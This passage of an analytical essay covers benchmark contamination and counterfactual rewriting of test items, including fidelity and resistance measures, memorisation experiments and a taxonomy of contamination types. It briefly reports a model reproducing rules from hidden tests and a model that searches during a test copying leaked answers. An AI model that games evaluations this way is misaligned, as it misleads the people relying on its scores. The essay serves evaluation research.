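Developers keep training new models on data that may include the original benchmark, the rewritten one or both, so a rewrite has to keep working on models that don't exist yet. The LastingBench scores can't show whether it will, because testing this requires two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on the original items. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for 20 other ways of altering a benchmark.

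### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues write a model's results on a benchmark as a list of ones and zeros, one for each question. Let R(M, D) be the results of a clean model M on the original benchmark D, where "clean" means that M has not trained on D. Let D′ be the altered benchmark and M′ the same model after training on D. The two measures are

Fidelity = 1 − H[ R(M, D), R(M, D′) ]

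Contamination resistance = 1 − H[ R(M, D′), R(M′, D′) ]

where H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the benchmark changes. Contamination resistance is the share of questions in the altered benchmark whose result stays the same when the model trains on the original.

Earlier studies often compared only total scores, which don't show which questions a model got right. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a five-question test. A clean model gets questions 1 and 2 right on the original test, and a contaminated model gets questions 4 and 5 right on the altered one. Both score 40%, so the alteration seems to have undone the contamination, even though the models got different questions right. The table adds an invented middle row so that both measures can be calculated.

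| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, altered test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, altered test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

The first two rows agree on three of the five questions, so fidelity is 0.6. The last two rows also agree on three, so resistance is 0.6 as well.

It is easy to do well on one measure alone. An unaltered benchmark has a fidelity of 1. If someone replaced a maths test with history questions, training on the maths would hardly affect the results, but fidelity would be lost. Low fidelity doesn't prove that the altered questions are bad. It means that their difficulty or subject has probably changed and that a person should check them. (For graded scores such as F1, Sun and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the two lists instead.)

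### Twenty ways of altering a benchmark

Sun and colleagues used five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths) and RepliQA, whose documents describe imaginary people and places. They started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination detectors. Such detectors are unreliable, so a few of the ten may still have seen the older benchmarks.

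The researchers then contaminated each model on purpose. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone.

Sixteen of the methods preserve a question's meaning, for example by adding typos or translating it. The other four have a language model write a new question and answer on a related topic. The table gives average MMLU results for some methods of each kind.

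| Change to the benchmark | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Six changes to wording and options combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question applying the same concept | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
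| New question analysing related concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small edits gave almost no protection. None of the sixteen meaning-preserving methods had significantly higher resistance than the unaltered version on every benchmark. The four meaning-changing methods had higher resistance than the unaltered version on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. Even those scores overstate how well the tests agree, because some results match by chance. If a model scores 60% on two unrelated tests, its results will match on 52% of the questions by chance (0.6² + 0.4²).

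Translating RepliQA's questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.96 and a resistance of 0.96 under intensive contamination, compared with a resistance of 0.60 for the unaltered questions. The fidelity score is probably inflated, because the prompt apparently left out the documents, so the clean models failed nearly every question, and a model that fails a question in both languages counts as a perfect match. (Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from contamination, so it scored at most about 7% before.) Hou and colleagues warn about a similar problem in their own field, where a method can score well by making a model fail everything if the clean model rarely succeeds. They group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and weight each group equally, which would also help here.

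On GSM8K, no method reached a resistance above 0.78, but low resistance doesn't have to come from remembered answers. Training on the benchmark's 1,319 maths problems may teach a model some maths, or just change which questions it happens to get right. Training a second copy of each model on the same amount of similar material from outside the benchmark would show how much of the change comes from ordinary training.

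### How counterfactual rewriting would score

Sun and colleagues didn't test the fidelity of counterfactual rewriting, but the LastingBench results put an upper limit on it. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 0.69 to 0.45, so at least 24% of its individual results must have changed. If GPT-4o was clean to begin with, fidelity would be at most 0.76. That limit is about the same as the fidelity of the meaning-changing methods on ARC-Challenge.

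However, some of this loss is intended. A clean model that knows of the 5th Earl of Exeter from Wikipedia can answer the original question from memory and fail the rewritten one. This lowers the rewrite's fidelity score, because Sun and colleagues assume that a clean model's original results reflect its true ability. On reading tests, that assumption is wrong whenever the model already knows the answer. Invented documents would give a fairer measure of the fidelity of counterfactual rewriting, because a clean model has nothing to remember about them.

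Resistance is harder to predict. A model that has memorised the original answer, "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", gets no marks for it on the rewritten item, so contamination should rarely raise its score. But contamination could lower the score, and the resistance measure includes correct answers lost as well as gained.

### When contamination lowers the score

A small extension of the memory-plus-reading calculation shows how this could happen. A contaminated model that remembers a share m of the original answers and reads with accuracy r scores m + (1 − m)r on the original benchmark. If it sticks to its memory on a share k of the remembered questions, whatever the passage states, its score on the rewritten benchmark should be

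r(1 − mk)

With r = 0.6, m = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the contaminated model scores 0.80 on the original benchmark and 0.51 on the rewritten one. A clean model that reads equally well scores 0.60 on both. Rewriting therefore changes the contaminated model's score from 20 points too high to nine points too low.

The contaminated model's lower score does reflect a real weakness, since it answers without using the passage, but that weakness may be limited to the leaked questions. The model might read a company's contracts just as well as an otherwise identical uncontaminated model and still rank lower on the rewritten benchmark.

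Some evidence supports the reversal. When Longpre and colleagues altered passages, T5 still gave the original answer far more often on questions it had trained on than on new ones with unfamiliar answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more recent case from programming, an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23% of the model's attempts at a set of computer tasks, its output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still applied the old one. The output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never included the hidden rules.

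Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, found a similar tendency with facts that had changed in the real world. They gave models a current Wikipedia article and a multiple-choice question whose options included the outdated answer. For Mistral-Nemo, the share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3% as the questions moved past the end of its training data, while correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%. The questions differed from one period to the next, so some of the change may have another cause. The result also concerns general knowledge, not leaked test items.

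Contamination could also raise the score on the rewritten benchmark. Original items that come with their passages are good practice at finding answers in long texts, and that skill carries over. An experiment could separate the two effects by using invented documents, which no model has seen, and training copies of one model in different ways:

- The clean copy gets no further training.
- The practice copy trains on similar questions about other invented documents.
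- The contaminated copy trains on the original test items and their answers.

The researchers would then rewrite the test passages, have people check them, and test all three copies on both the original and rewritten versions, with the passages included. If the bias reverses, the contaminated copy will do worse than the practice copy on the rewritten items, and many of its extra errors will be original answers. If the two copies do equally well, the rewriting has worked. If the two copies' results differ on 15% of 1,000 items, the difference in scores would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect the nine-point gap in the example.

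The experiment should count gains and losses separately, as Hou and colleagues do. If contamination raises the chance of success on half the questions and lowers it equally on the rest, the average doesn't move, even though every question has changed. The experiment should also include a contaminated copy trained on the questions and answers without the passages, because a web page that leaks a benchmark may omit its long passages.

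### Whether false answers are harder to memorise

Fang and colleagues argue that models are less likely to memorise rewritten data because it is harder to learn. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMultihopQA for ten epochs (passes through the data). All four models had a higher training loss on the rewritten version throughout.

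Training loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the text it is learning to predict. For one token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. If each answer is a single token and the model initially assigns 0.6 to the original answer and 0.01 to the replacement, the losses are about 0.5 and 4.6. This initial gap shows only that the model assigns a low probability to the false answer, which was the purpose of the rewrite.

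A model can memorise the replacement answer even if its loss is still higher than the original's at the end of training. Suppose training raises the probability of the original answer to 0.99 and that of the replacement to 0.80. The losses are then 0.01 and 0.22, but the model would normally give the trained answer in both cases. The higher loss means the model has fitted the replacement less closely so far, and further training may close the gap.

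The training was also short. Fang and colleagues' settings process 48 examples per update, so ten epochs would take 40 to 50 updates if they used the 200 items from LongBench. A developer whose training data contains many copies of the benchmark could easily exceed that number.

Sun and colleagues' results on RepliQA show that models can learn false facts well. Mild contamination raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 53.8 percentage points and intensive contamination raised it by 78.7. Yi-1.5-34B gained 83.1 and 92.9 points, though Falcon3-10B gained less than two points at either level. The facts in RepliQA don't contradict real ones, so a model might need more repetition to learn a fact that does, such as that the 7th Earl's grandfather was Edmund Cecil of Stamford. Fang and colleagues could have tested this by asking their fine-tuned models the rewritten questions without the context and counting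 how often they gave the replacement answers.

### After the rewritten items are published

Fang and colleagues published their revised datasets on GitHub, where a crawl for training data can collect them. A later model may then answer the Exeter question correctly from memory, giving "Edmund Cecil of Stamford" as earlier models gave the 5th Earl. Hou and colleagues raise this objection to rebuilt benchmarks in general.

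*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows that a model can memorize most of a published test. The researchers gave four base models (models that have had no assistant training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

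When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway. The method would also miss most leaks in a benchmark like LastingBench, because it counts an item as leaked only if the model reproduces the question, context and answer in full, and few models would reproduce thousands of words of context exactly.

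False answers also make it easier to detect whether a model has seen the rewritten benchmark in training. Suppose the original answer is the 5th Earl and the replacement is Edmund Cecil of Stamford. A model that names the 5th Earl without seeing the passage may simply know the family's history, but one that names Edmund Cecil almost certainly saw the rewritten benchmark, because it has no other reason to believe this. Benchmark designers could ask each new model the questions without the passages and count the replacement answers. Since a model may occasionally guess a plausible replacement, they would have to leave out yes/no and comparison questions and compare the count with that of models released before the rewrite.

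### Fresh variants, private tests and new facts

Designers can try to stay ahead of leaks by generating a new set of rewrites for each round of testing. LastingBench already writes several versions of each passage, so this takes only modest computing. Human checking is the larger burden, and would take one person about ten working days per round at the pace of the LV-Eval annotators. Templates like MemoReason's make later variants easier to produce after the initial work. Each new set may also differ in difficulty, so every model has to be tested on the same set, and scores can't be compared with those from earlier rounds. The original answer is wrong in every variant, so a model trained on the original benchmark could be at a disadvantage in every round.

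Keeping the rewritten items private avoids having to replace them constantly. But outsiders then can't check for defective rewrites, which is a serious drawback because rewriting can go wrong in so many ways. Privacy is also hard to maintain, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. A reasonable compromise is to keep each set private while it is in use and publish it when the next set is ready.

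AntiLeakBench uses real facts that changed after a model's training data ended. Its program searches Wikidata for these changes, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then finds a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change, checks that the article's summary mentions both Messi and the new club, and fills in a question template. For multi-hop questions, it adds facts such as who coaches the club. Human checkers found 97% to 99% of the contexts and answers correct.

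This has a major advantage over counterfactual rewriting. The article contradicts what the model learned but is true, so a model that follows the text also gives the true answer. Nobody has to decide whether the model was right to reject a false passage.

Updating AntiLeakBench takes no human labour, only a new copy of Wikidata and another run of the program. But its questions cover only things that change, such as players' clubs, so it can't preserve an existing benchmark like HotpotQA. Comparing several models also requires facts newer than the training data of all of them, which may leave only a few months of changes to draw on. The next generation of models will be trained on those facts too.

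Wu, Pan and colleagues call the results "strictly contamination-free", which is too strong. Outsiders can't verify the training cutoff dates that developers report. Newspapers may also report a transfer before its official date, so it could be in the training data even if that date is after the cutoff. Only the first fact in a multi-hop question has to be new, so a model that guesses the club might be able to name the coach from memory.

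### Where rewriting fits among the kinds of contamination

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues classified contamination into five types by which remedies fail against it. Each type after the first can survive the main remedy for the type before it. The last column of the table applies their scheme to counterfactual rewriting.

| Type | What the model has access to | Main remedies | Effect of counterfactual rewriting |
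|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | Keep the test private | Makes the original answer wrong, until the rewritten items leak |
| Derivative | The source behind the item, such as a Wikipedia article | Track sources, or require facts from several of them | Makes the original answer wrong, though the model may still prefer it |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the question asks it to predict | Ask about events that are still undecided | Hardly relevant, since the passage contains the answer |
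| Distributional | Many questions of the same form | Vary the items, or generate new ones | Little, because the question keeps its form |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the model and review what it did | Depends on what the model finds |

Keeping a test private addresses only direct contamination. The main advantage of counterfactual rewriting over secrecy is that it also addresses derivative contamination, which matters most for benchmarks made from Wikipedia. Rewriting does much less against distributional contamination. For example, Qwen3-8B may have scored high on the original 2WikiMultihopQA questions because it was trained on questions with similar templates.

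Rewriting a passage only partly protects against acquired contamination, in which a model finds answers during the test. A model that searches the web for the 7th Earl's grandfather will find the real one and be marked wrong, but if it finds the published dataset, it can copy the replacement answer without reading the passage. Generating new rewrites on the day of the test wouldn't necessarily help, because the model could still find them if someone had put them online. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat acquired contamination as a property of each test run, and ask evaluators to report whether the model had network access and whether anyone reviewed its transcripts.
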